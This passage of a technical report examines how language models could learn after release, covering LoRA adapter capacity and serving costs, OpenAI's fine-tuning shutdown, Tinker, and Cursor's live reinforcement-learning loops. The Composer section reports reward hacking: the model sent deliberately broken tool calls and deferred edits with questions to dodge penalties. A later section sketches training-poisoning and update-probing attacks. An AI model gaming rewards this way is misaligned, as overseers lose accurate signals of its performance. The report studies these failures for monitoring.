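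For reinforcement learning, where the model tries a task and receives a score, even a rank-1 adapter matched full training on mathematics problems. Each score provides roughly one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines Lab has an interest in this conclusion because it sells LoRA training, but the capacity that Tan and colleagues measured supports it.

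Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures, so models that score equally on the trained task could still differ on other tasks.

The training method also affects what an adapter can learn from a user. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in the training data of a small Qwen model and trained the same adapter in two ways. With supervised training, which shows the model the right answer, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, it stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded. An adapter that learns only from approval could probably learn a preferred tone, but not a customer's account number.

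Even supervised training needed repetition. An eight-digit number contains 26.4 bits. After three passes over the data, the adapter retained 4.5 of those bits when the number appeared once in the data and 23.8 when it appeared sixteen times. If a user mentioned a fact only once, the provider would therefore have to generate more examples of it.

### A million adapters for a trillion-parameter model

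Inkling, the frontier model used in the private-copy estimate, has 66 layers, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *thinkingmachines/Inkling*. If every layer has the full 258 experts and each expert has three matrices of 6,144 by 3,072, the model has 964 billion expert weights, close to its actual total of 975 billion parameters. A rank-1 adapter on every expert matrix would have 471 million parameters and take up 0.94 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

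The table shows what a million users would need if each had one adapter. It assumes storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, roughly what large cloud companies charge for ordinary storage. The last column assumes 38 simultaneous users, about the busy-hour load on the four-GPU machine from the first section, which 300 people shared. One petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes.

| Adapter on every expert | Size of one | A million in storage | Storage per user, per year | GPU memory for 38 active users |
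|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 64 | 60 GB | 60 PB | $14.46 | 2,290 GB |
| Rank 8 | 7.5 GB | 7.5 PB | $1.81 | 286 GB |
| Rank 1 | 0.94 GB | 0.94 PB | $0.23 | 36 GB |

Disk storage is affordable even for the largest adapter, although keeping old versions for rollback would multiply the cost. GPU memory is about 2,000 times as expensive per gigabyte. At CoreWeave's list price of $367,920 a year for a machine with 744 GB, each gigabyte costs about $495 a year, though that price also includes the processors.

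Inkling's base weights leave about 150 GB free on that machine. The rank-1 adapters fit and leave most of that space for KV caches. At rank 8, the adapters need almost twice the free space. A separate LoRA server of the same size could hold 98 of them, enough for two or three machines running the base model. This would add about 40% to the hardware. At rank 64, each machine running the base model would need three more machines to hold adapters.

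A rank-1 adapter looks large enough for one person. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 940 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising typical training text takes around one bit per token. Someone who exchanges 10,000 tokens a day with the model would produce 3.65 million a year, which would fill only 4% of the adapter even at ten bits per token. The main uncertainty is that Tan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and Inkling is 650 times as large. An organisation with a billion tokens of documents could need a higher rank, but it could spread the cost across the many employees sharing the adapter.

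Early tests on very large models suggest that the computation is manageable. Mind Lab used 64 GPUs to train an adapter on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 by reinforcement learning. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* reports that Inkling, with adapters on its attention, expert and output layers, ran only 0.9% slower on eight B200 GPUs when four requests used four different adapters than when they shared one. However, four requests is a very small batch, and the test did not include loading adapters from storage.

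Loading could be the harder part for adapters that keep changing. Mind Lab built a million rank-1 adapters for Qwen3-30B, which should take up about 100 TB, and served subsets of them on a four-GPU machine. The machine kept up to 550 adapters in main memory and ran up to 64 different ones in a batch. When requests arrived for 16 adapters still in storage, the machine loaded them one after another at about 1.4 seconds each, so the last was ready after 23 seconds. In another test, loading 16 new adapters during live traffic raised the 95th-percentile wait for existing users from 0.5 to 21 seconds.

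The adapters were small, but each consisted of 37,248 separate arrays of numbers. Packing these into 672 arrays made the final step of loading more than eight times faster. *MinT* also protects existing users by loading new adapters in the background and making them available only when they are ready. Preparing 32 adapters this way took 409 seconds. At that rate, if a provider retrained every user's adapter overnight, a machine with 300 users would need just over an hour to load the new ones.

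## OpenAI's fine-tuning service and its closure

OpenAI opened its fine-tuning service in August 2023, starting with GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Customers supplied their own examples, and each received a private version of the model. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way, so the service is probably the largest commercial trial of per-customer weights at a frontier developer. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will end all training through the service in January 2027.

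### What customers paid for

In August 2024 OpenAI extended the service to GPT-4o, then its main model. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) priced training at $25 per million tokens. Using the tuned model cost $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 50% more than the untuned model's $2.50 and $10.

Training was cheap for a business. Three passes over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use 30 million tokens and cost $750. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide recommends starting with 50 examples, which would cost $3.75 at the same length and number of passes.

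A 50% premium could not have paid for a private copy of the model for each customer, so customers almost certainly shared the base weights. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud also sells OpenAI's models, uses LoRA for fine-tuning, and OpenAI probably does something similar. LoRazor measured a doubling of cost per token with 128 adapters in one batch, which is a larger increase than OpenAI's premium. But OpenAI's traffic may well have been concentrated on a few busy adapters, which are cheaper to serve.

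Customers could recover the premium by shortening their prompts, because a tuned model needs fewer instructions. For a request with a 500-token question and a 300-token answer, tuning at GPT-4o's prices saved money only if it replaced more than 850 tokens of instructions and examples. Many providers now discount prompt text that their servers have recently processed. The discount is 80% on Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). If the same discount applied to the instructions in a GPT-4o prompt, tuning would have to replace more than 4,250 tokens to save money.

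Fine-tuning's quality advantage could also be brief. Cosine, an early customer, built a coding assistant on a tuned GPT-4o. The assistant scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, which was the best score at the time. Less than two years later, Inkling scored 77.6% without customer tuning, according to NeuronFeed's *Thinking Machines debuts open weight Inkling AI model with 975B parameters*. Some of that gain may come from test problems leaking into later training data.

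OpenAI lets customers start a new fine-tuning job from a model they have already tuned, so the service came closer to post-release learning than its usual description suggests. A company could in principle have collected its staff's corrections every day and trained the model on them every night.

### The safety checks

OpenAI checked each fine-tuning job twice. Before training, an automatic screen examined the training file, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains. After training, OpenAI tested the model for 13 categories of harm, including hate, violence and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in any category failed, OpenAI blocked the model and told the customer which categories were responsible. Microsoft applies the same two stages on Azure and doesn't charge for a job that fails because of harmful training data.

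Neither check measures whether a tuned model has become worse at its ordinary tasks. OpenAI leaves that to customers and advises them to build their own tests before tuning.

Developers complained mainly that the checks were unpredictable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported retraining GPT-4.1 mini with the same settings on a dataset that had passed earlier, but the new model failed. The data consisted of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem, so the data was probably not at fault. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, one developer reported an "unsafe training file" error on material they considered harmless, and another complained that a dataset was blocked a month after they had prepared it.

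Sometimes the safety tests themselves malfunctioned. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* includes a log of one affected job. Training took 47 minutes and produced a model. The safety evaluation then hit internal errors, and its third attempt, which began 41 minutes later, also failed. In October 2025, several other developers reported similar errors in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*.

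A support forum attracts people with problems, so these threads can't show how often jobs failed. But unreliable checks matter more for a model that keeps learning. A customer who tunes a model once can wait a day or two for a fix, while one who tunes it every night goes through the checks 365 times a year, and even a 1% false alarm rate would block three or four of those updates.

### The closure timetable

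The newest models open to self-serve tuning date from April 2025. OpenAI's guides list only the GPT-4.1 family for supervised tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement tuning. OpenAI never added GPT-5 or its successors to these lists. In the forum thread *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, users were already asking what would happen to their tuned models when GPT-5 offered no tuning.

OpenAI set out the closure in stages on its deprecations page, which also gives the shutdown dates of the base models.

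| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train |
| January 6, 2027 | All new training jobs end |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with all their tuned versions |

OpenAI promised that tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models. This promise helps most customers little, since a model trained on the last permitted day will run for eight days. GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini had shutdown dates in 2026, so every model in OpenAI's tuning guides should be gone by mid-January.

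OpenAI announced the January 14 shutdowns three months in advance. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its policy allows less for specialised variants or where safety or compliance requires it. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which would bring back much of the cost of a private copy.

### Why the learning disappears with the base model

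A LoRA adapter is a correction to one set of weights. Its thin matrices respond to certain directions in that model's internal vectors, and those directions no longer carry the same meaning in a new base model. If the new model has different dimensions, the matrices don't fit. An adapter may still work after a light update to its base, where most directions keep their meaning, but this becomes less likely the more the base changes.

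The most reliable way to transfer the learning to a new model is to keep the training data and train again. The computing costs little, as the $750 example suggests, but the customer also has to repeat the testing and safety checks. Examples chosen to correct the old model's mistakes may not suit the new one. If the adapter learned from users' conversations, the provider must also keep those conversations for as long as it may need to rebuild the adapter, which many users and companies may not accept.

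A customer without the original data could ask the old tuned model many questions and train the new base model on its answers. OpenAI recommends this technique, called distillation, for passing skills from a large model to a smaller one. It copies the old model's mistakes along with its skills, and it only works while the old model is still running. OpenAI's customers also cannot use it to train GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because they cannot tune that model.

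OpenAI also seems to be retiring base models sooner. Going by the dates in its model names and its shutdown schedule, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will last 29 months and GPT-4.1 will last 21, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 will each last about 16 or 17. The schedule exaggerates the trend because it leaves out newer models that have no retirement date yet. Still, an adapter that learned steadily over a base model's 16-month life, then started again from nothing on the next model, would hold only eight months of learning on average.

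This barrier to per-customer learning may be getting worse, because faster progress in base models shortens the life of each adapter and makes the next base model more attractive than the old one with its adapter.

### Tinker, the opposite bet

Thinking Machines Lab, run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, is building its business on customisation. Its first product was Tinker, which lets customers write their own training procedure while the company runs the GPUs. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, with a default rank of 32.

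Tinker launched in October 2025 and began charging the following month. Training now costs much less than it did on GPT-4o. Huynh lists prices from July 17, 2026, including $0.44 per million training tokens on the small Qwen3-8B and $4.84 on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. The 30 million tokens that cost $750 on GPT-4o would cost $145 on Kimi. Huynh, who works for the GPU rental company Beam, argues that customers who can keep a GPU busy pay less by renting one.

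In July, however, the company raised Tinker's training prices by about 10% and its prices for running models by about 50%, which it blamed on the rising cost of computing. Tinker also charges $0.10 per gigabyte a month for storage, five times the figure used for the million-adapter estimate in the previous section. At that price, a rank-8 adapter on every Inkling expert would cost $9 a year to store, which is still minor.

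Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on July 15, 2026. *Inkling* (2026) acknowledges that stronger models exist and presents the model as a good base for customisation. In one demonstration, Inkling fine-tuned itself never to use the letter "e", a rule that prompting alone doesn't reliably enforce. The model wrote the test, generated the training data and ran the job through Tinker. This was a toy task that was easy to test, but it suggests that the skilled labour in fine-tuning may soon cost less. For many of OpenAI's customers, that labour was probably a bigger expense than the training tokens.

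The company released two more models in November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. Customers could tune it on Tinker from November 5, and the company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. The model solved an average of 54 out of 69 GPU programming tasks, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so customers give up some general ability in exchange for control.

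Inkling 2 Mini followed on November 20. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that it has 26.4 billion parameters, takes up about 20 GB of memory and runs on a laptop. Someone who runs it on their own laptop does not share batches with other users, so a personal adapter adds almost nothing to the cost of serving the model. However, the model is much weaker than those in data centres.

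LLM Reference's *Tinker*, a third-party catalogue, listed prices for three models on November 23. Inkling 2 Mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The original Inkling cost $1.87 and $4.68, compared with $1.00 and $4.05 at the hosting company Baseten.

Tinker provides less evidence about serving adapters than about training them. Cloudflare's *Inkling* documentation describes Tinker's Inkling service as suitable for testing and internal use, not heavy production traffic. Customers can download their adapters and run them elsewhere, but then they need a host for the base model. Doubleword's *Inkling* service shut down on October 30, three and a half months after the model's release.

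Tinker retires base models too. In June 2026 it dropped every model it had launched with eight months earlier, including the Llama 3 family. Those models have public weights, so customers who had downloaded their adapters could keep using them on other machines, whereas OpenAI's customers can't do that when it retires their base model.

Thinking Machines Lab was close to raising $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The deal had not closed by November 9, and several leading engineers had recently left. In September, Nvidia was expected to supply about half of the money, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*. The valuation is weak evidence of demand for fine-tuning, because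 Nvidia sells the chips that such a company needs and the money also pays for training new models.

### High cost or low demand?

OpenAI told customers that demand had fallen. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email from the company saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. The break-even calculation for GPT-4o supports the claim that prompting is cheaper. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for the prompting approach, but the quotations come from OpenAI.

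Other people suspect that the company wanted to save money, as one developer does, without evidence, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. A GPU shortage could also have contributed, since rental prices were rising and a lightly used model ties up hardware. This is conjecture, and the email as Sawers quotes it doesn't mention a shortage.

OpenAI is partly responsible for the low demand. By May 2026 its customers were choosing between a tuned model from April 2025 and an untuned GPT-5.5, and many would have picked the newer model even if they valued tuning. It is unknown how many would have paid to tune GPT-5.5, because the self-serve platform never offered it. Prompting still didn't meet some customers' needs. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who writes fictional characters with a tuned GPT-4.1 says that prompts and retrieved notes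 can't keep a personality consistent.

Keeping old base models running may have cost OpenAI more than serving the adapters. The adapters were probably not the main problem, since OpenAI served them for years at a 50% premium, and Sawers notes that Google still offers managed tuning of Gemini and Amazon of Claude. Each old base model needs its own GPUs, and as ordinary users move to newer models, the provider has to serve the tuned versions in small, inefficient batches. Opening GPT-5.5 to tuning would have committed OpenAI to keeping it running for those customers too. It would also have meant more safety work, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards and a more capable model can do more harm without them.

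Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, says that fine-tuning works but requires too much money and time, and carries too much risk, for both vendors and users compared with the alternatives. This seems to be the best explanation for the closure. Demand was too low to justify testing, support and maintaining old models, even though serving an adapter had become cheap.

The closure is weaker evidence about firms that can carry this burden themselves. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, likewise described low demand among ordinary developers, but he sees a small group of companies training models more than ever on data from their own products. His examples are Cognition, which makes a coding agent, and Cursor.

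## Cursor: a new shared checkpoint every five hours

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, and its developer has trained two of them on users' behaviour. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that carries out instructions by reading files, running commands and changing code. For both models, the company has replaced the shared checkpoint several times a day, so Cursor is probably the best public example of frequent shared updates. Nearly all the evidence comes from Cursor and from Fireworks AI, which runs Composer's servers during training and sells the same service to others.

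### Tab, the earlier and faster loop

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, and the user either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing.

Too many unwanted suggestions distract people. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, dealt with this in 2022 by adding a small separate model that scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor changed Tab's own weights by reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

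0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and almost the entire reduction came from suggestions that users would have rejected. Fewer unwanted suggestions help users concentrate, but this is a modest kind of learning, because Tab mostly got better at recognizing when to suggest nothing.

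Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At average traffic, Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor's hurry comes from its training method, the policy gradient. A policy is a model regarded as a way of choosing actions, and the method estimates how the average reward J would change if the weights θ changed slightly:

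∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here, s is the situation (the user's code), a is the action the model took, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model with weights θ takes that action. Training makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward was negative.

The formula holds exactly only when the average, E, is taken over actions that the current weights produced, and after one update the collected actions come from an older model. Suppose users reject long suggestions, and one update shortens them to the right length. A second update on the same data, which still includes many long, rejected suggestions, would shorten them further and could make them too terse. Statistical corrections can reweight old actions according to how likely the new model is to take them, but the estimate gets noisier as the new model becomes less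 like the old one.

The same reasoning explains Composer's short cycle. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy, meaning that the model being trained also generated the data. Even then, the signal is noisy and each step needs a large batch. Frequent release is part of the training method because every step needs people's reactions to the latest weights.

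With mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, data can be slightly off-policy even when the server and trainer use the same checkpoint. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences can change which experts are chosen. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks gives the example of a token for which the server used expert 7 and the trainer picked expert 9, so that training would adjust an expert that had played no part in the answer. Removing all rounding differences would make the system two or three times slower. Cursor and Fireworks instead had the server record which experts it used for each token and had the trainer reuse them. They did this for Composer's simulated training, but a provider that trains a large MoE model on live traffic would probably need its production servers to keep the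 same record.

### The Composer loop

In each cycle, the editor records how people respond to the work of the current Composer checkpoint, and Cursor's data pipeline turns those responses into rewards. Once Cursor has gathered billions of tokens of interaction with that checkpoint, it updates all the model's weights rather than training an adapter. It then runs its evaluation suites on the new checkpoint, including CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from its own engineers' sessions. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint through Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model for the user.

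This takes about five hours, which allows four or five releases a day at most. Jackson and colleagues don't break the five hours down, but other figures give some idea of where the time goes. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit. In Composer 2's simulated training, a step took 5 to 15 minutes, and sending the new weights to the servers usually took less than a minute. Live steps take longer because they use larger batches, but most of the time probably goes on collecting reactions, training on them and testing the result, with little spent on moving the weights.

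Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests. Users kept the agent's edits in their code 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, error margins or starting levels, and they don't say how many update cycles produced these gains. Part of the fall in latency may come from shorter answers, though the other two measures suggest that the answers stayed as good.

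The gains look small next to those from ordinary development. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives CursorBench scores of 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2, after a change of base model, further training on code and a large run of simulated reinforcement learning. Comparing a benchmark score with a rate of kept edits is only a rough guide, but the people involved seem to agree with the result, and Dzhulgakov calls live learning the "cherry on top".

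According to the interview, live training can't replace simulated training. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training compares the attempts. If 15 out of 16 succeed, the task was easy and one more success means little. A real user supplies only one attempt, so a good reaction may mean that Composer did well or that the task was easy. Strictly on-policy training also leaves expensive GPUs idle while the reactions come in. Simulated training avoids this by letting the trainer and the servers work continuously, but the data is slightly stale.

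| | Tab, live | Composer, live | Composer 2, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights every | 1.5 to 2 hours | about 5 hours | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Source of reward | user accepts or ignores a suggestion | user's later behaviour | checks of the finished work |
| Attempts per task | one | one | many |
| A bad attempt costs | a distraction | a real user's time | GPU time |

Live learning also requires a model that is already good, because people stop using a bad one and it then gets no feedback. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says Cursor first teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation, and starts live learning only once the model is good.

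Live training adds real users, who are much harder to simulate than a computer. It also removes a weakness of simulations. According to Cassano, the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it, and so learns tricks that are useless in the product.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Composer did this at least twice in the live loop.

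To read a file or run a command, Composer issues a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which that call was invalid. Composer then learned to issue deliberately broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a real attempt with a success rate of p earns 2p − 1 on average. A broken call earns 0, so it is the better choice whenever p is below one half. Tab's reward also included a zero, for showing nothing, but Cursor had put that one in on purpose. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed it.

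In the other, subtler episode, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some clarifying questions are welcome, so no single one looked like a fault. But the reward never came to favour editing again, and the share of responses containing an edit dropped steeply. Cursor caught this by monitoring that share over time, and then changed the reward.

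Tests that compare each checkpoint with the previous one are poorly suited to this kind of drift. A release every five hours produces about 34 checkpoints a week. If each edited 1% less often than the one before, no single change would look alarming, but editing would fall by 29% over the week.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users complain, while a simulated test would record a higher score. This is true if the complaints reach the reward or a monitor. In the first episode, Cursor was discarding the examples in which users had reason to complain. In the second, an extra question probably annoyed users too little to register.

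Careful monitoring seems to matter more than whether the training is live. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes workarounds that the model found in simulation too. Asked to rebuild a deleted function, it recovered the function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another task it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both workarounds by using AI agents as monitoring tools. In live training, a flaw reaches users within hours, though the next checkpoint can also correct it within hours.

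### Which models the results cover

Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor did not mention Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2 and admitted using it after users found out. One of Cursor's vice presidents then said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

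The published A/B results are for the older Composer 1.5, whose size is unknown. When the first Composer came out, the software developer Simon Willison noted that a Cursor researcher avoided questions about its base model (Willison, 2025). Digital Applied, a marketing agency's blog, reports that Composer 1.5 used the same pretrained model as the first Composer, with 20 times as much reinforcement learning.

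| Version | Base model | Public evidence of live training |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 (October 2025) | undisclosed | none |
| Composer 1.5 | apparently the same as Composer 1 | A/B results |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | Kimi K2.5 | interview describes the loop as running, without results |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | Kimi K2.5 | none in the launch announcement |

Cursor has shown measured gains from live training on a model of unknown size. It has also said that it was still training on live use after launching a trillion-parameter model, but it gave no results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that this larger model, Composer 2.5, scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at high settings. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for the Claude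 model. Those scores are for the released model, and live training may have contributed nothing to them.

It is unclear whether the loop still runs in late 2026. In July, Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). That month it also launched Grok 4.5, a larger model it had trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of that size. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14. By November 4, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and no longer listed Composer. The product became Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

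A menu is weak evidence, and the company could be running the same loop on a Grok model without announcing it. User data is certainly still used to train the shared models, but by a slower route. Cursor says Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data that record developers working with agents. Grok 4.6 followed about five weeks later.

### Getting new weights to the servers

Composer 2 provides good figures on copying a checkpoint to every server, one of the barriers in the opening list. The figures come from the simulated training run, but Cassano says the live loop uses the same technology to move its weights.

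Each training step produced a snapshot of about 1 TB. The trainer ran in one place, but the servers that generated attempts were spread over four distant clusters, so new weights had to cross oceans every few minutes. Some of the GPUs in these clusters ran Composer 1.5 for users at busy times and joined the training run in quiet hours.

The system sent only the differences between checkpoints. Reinforcement learning changes weights by tiny amounts, and rounding probably erases many of these changes when the weights are stored. In the 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a change of 0.01% usually leaves the stored number unchanged. Dzhulgakov puts the differences at perhaps a twentieth of the full model, or 50 GB. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts them at "a handful of gigabytes", which would be less than a hundredth of the model. His figure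 may have been rough, or the differences may have shrunk as training stabilised.

Every training process compares its part of the weights with what it last uploaded, compresses the difference and sends it to ordinary cloud storage. Each serving cluster downloads these differences and applies them to the weights it already has, and the result matches the trainer's copy bit for bit. Each difference can only be applied to the version before it, so the system also stores full snapshots, which a server can use to recover if it misses an update.

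According to Sequoia Capital's interview, a transfer usually took under a minute, or a few minutes in the worst conditions, and the server stopped generating for about 30 seconds while it swapped the weights.

Sending only the differences is essential when the weights change every ten minutes, but a five-hour cycle could send the full weights each time. Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, a full terabyte takes 80 seconds and a 50 GB difference takes 4. The option to send everything is useful in live training, where a single large step may change many more of the stored numbers than a simulated one does. The 30-second pause also becomes negligible, falling from 5% of a ten-minute cycle to less than 0.2% of a five-hour one.

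Distributing new weights for a shared update therefore costs almost nothing. However, sending differences does not reduce the memory that private copies take up.

### Sessions that are open during the swap

A provider can hide the 30-second pause from users by updating a few machines at a time and sending requests to the others, though different users will get different versions for some minutes. Loading the new weights next to the old ones would avoid the pause, but it needs memory for two copies. The four-GPU machine that runs Inkling has no room for a second copy, so on a machine like that the new weights have to overwrite the old ones.

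Sessions in progress are harder to switch to a new checkpoint because their KV caches were computed with the old weights. Agents may work for hours, so with several releases a day, letting every session finish on the old version would mean reserving GPUs for two or three versions at once. The alternative is to reprocess the session's text with the new weights.

Prices suggest that reprocessing is cheap. The Batch lists Composer 2.5 at $0.50 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens the server has cached. A session at the model's limit of 200,000 tokens would cost 10 cents to process again and 4 cents to read from the cache, so each update adds at most 6 cents per open session. Timing is a bigger concern than price, because a machine that has just swapped its weights loses all its caches at once and has to rebuild them before users get their next token. Updating machines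 in turn spreads out this work.

The remaining option is to keep the old cache and continue with the new weights, so the model uses intermediate results computed by a slightly different version of itself. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor switched weights in the middle of an attempt so that later tokens came from a newer model, which kept the data closer to on-policy. Training worked despite these switches, but successive versions were only minutes apart. A user might notice if the model changed halfway through a long task after five hours of live training, especially if the update had altered how it uses tools.

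### What a general assistant lacks

Programmers give an unusually clear signal without meaning to, because they soon either keep the code or delete it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy dispute may never come back, and a pleased reply shows only that the answer sounded right. Training on such reactions would reward confident and agreeable answers, including wrong ones. Composer learned to exploit gaps in a reward based on what users did, and a reward based on how satisfied they seem has more of these gaps.

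Feedback is also slowing down for Cursor, because agents are taking on longer tasks and users may return only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect the resulting signals to be rarer but clearer, since the user judges finished work. Cassano says the company was shortening the cycle while it worked out the right settings, but will later have to lengthen it again because of the slower feedback. If an agent works for a day before anyone looks at the result, changing its weights every five hours would make the data stale. Better agents therefore raise the minimum length of an on-policy cycle, even as the engineering gets faster.

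Cursor also benefits from needing Composer to do only one thing well. Cassano compares the weights to a storage drive and wants all of it used for software engineering inside Cursor. If an update makes Composer worse at poetry or Portuguese, few customers will mind, so the evaluation suites can concentrate on code. The provider of a general assistant has to preserve everything its users rely on, and on Cursor's schedule it would have to check all of it within hours, before any safety review.

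A shared update also trains the model to suit the average user. If one company wants long comments in its code and another wants none, their rewards roughly cancel. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would require separate weights or adapters and much more data per customer. Suppose a heavy user of agents gets through ten million tokens a day, most of it code that the model rereads at every turn, and that a useful training step takes a billion tokens. A firm with 300 such developers could supply three steps a day, while one developer would need 100 days to supply a single step. A specialised model might learn from smaller batches because its users agree more, but it would have to learn from far less data before this method could work for individuals.

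### One customer's data in another customer's answers

The most serious objection to shared updates is that the model may reveal to one customer what it learned from another. Reinforcement learning seems fairly safe, since it stored none of the codes that Tan and colleagues planted. But their model had to guess the codes, whereas a coding agent can read an internal address or an access key in the customer's files and write it into an edit. If the user keeps the edit, training makes those exact tokens more likely in that situation.

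A secret that appears once among billions of tokens should have little effect on the model, and much of the update will strengthen its harmless general tendency to copy names from open files. The secrets most likely to surface elsewhere are those that are repeated, such as the name of an internal library or unannounced product, which a large company's sessions may mention thousands of times. Jackson and colleagues report no test for such leaks.

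The slower route through ordinary training could carry a higher risk. If Grok 4.5 learned to predict the text of users' sessions, and not just which actions they approved of, it could memorise that text more directly.

Frequent releases may also help attackers. An attacker can ask the model the same questions before and after each update and look for changed answers, which narrows the search to what the model has just learned. Attackers can also influence training, for instance by running many accounts that reward Composer for using a vulnerable software package. Large batches dilute this feedback, but attackers need fewer accounts when the situation is rarer. Few honest users may ever use an obscure package, so a small group could supply most of the feedback about it.

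A provider can remove keys and passwords before training and leave out customers who object. Neither step removes confidential designs or business logic from the remaining data, because these look like ordinary code. Giving each organisation its own adapter keeps what the model learns inside that organisation, but adds the serving costs described earlier. For companies with valuable secrets, this isolation may be a stronger reason to pay for separate weights than any gain in quality.

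## Forgetting experiments: how much old ability each update costs

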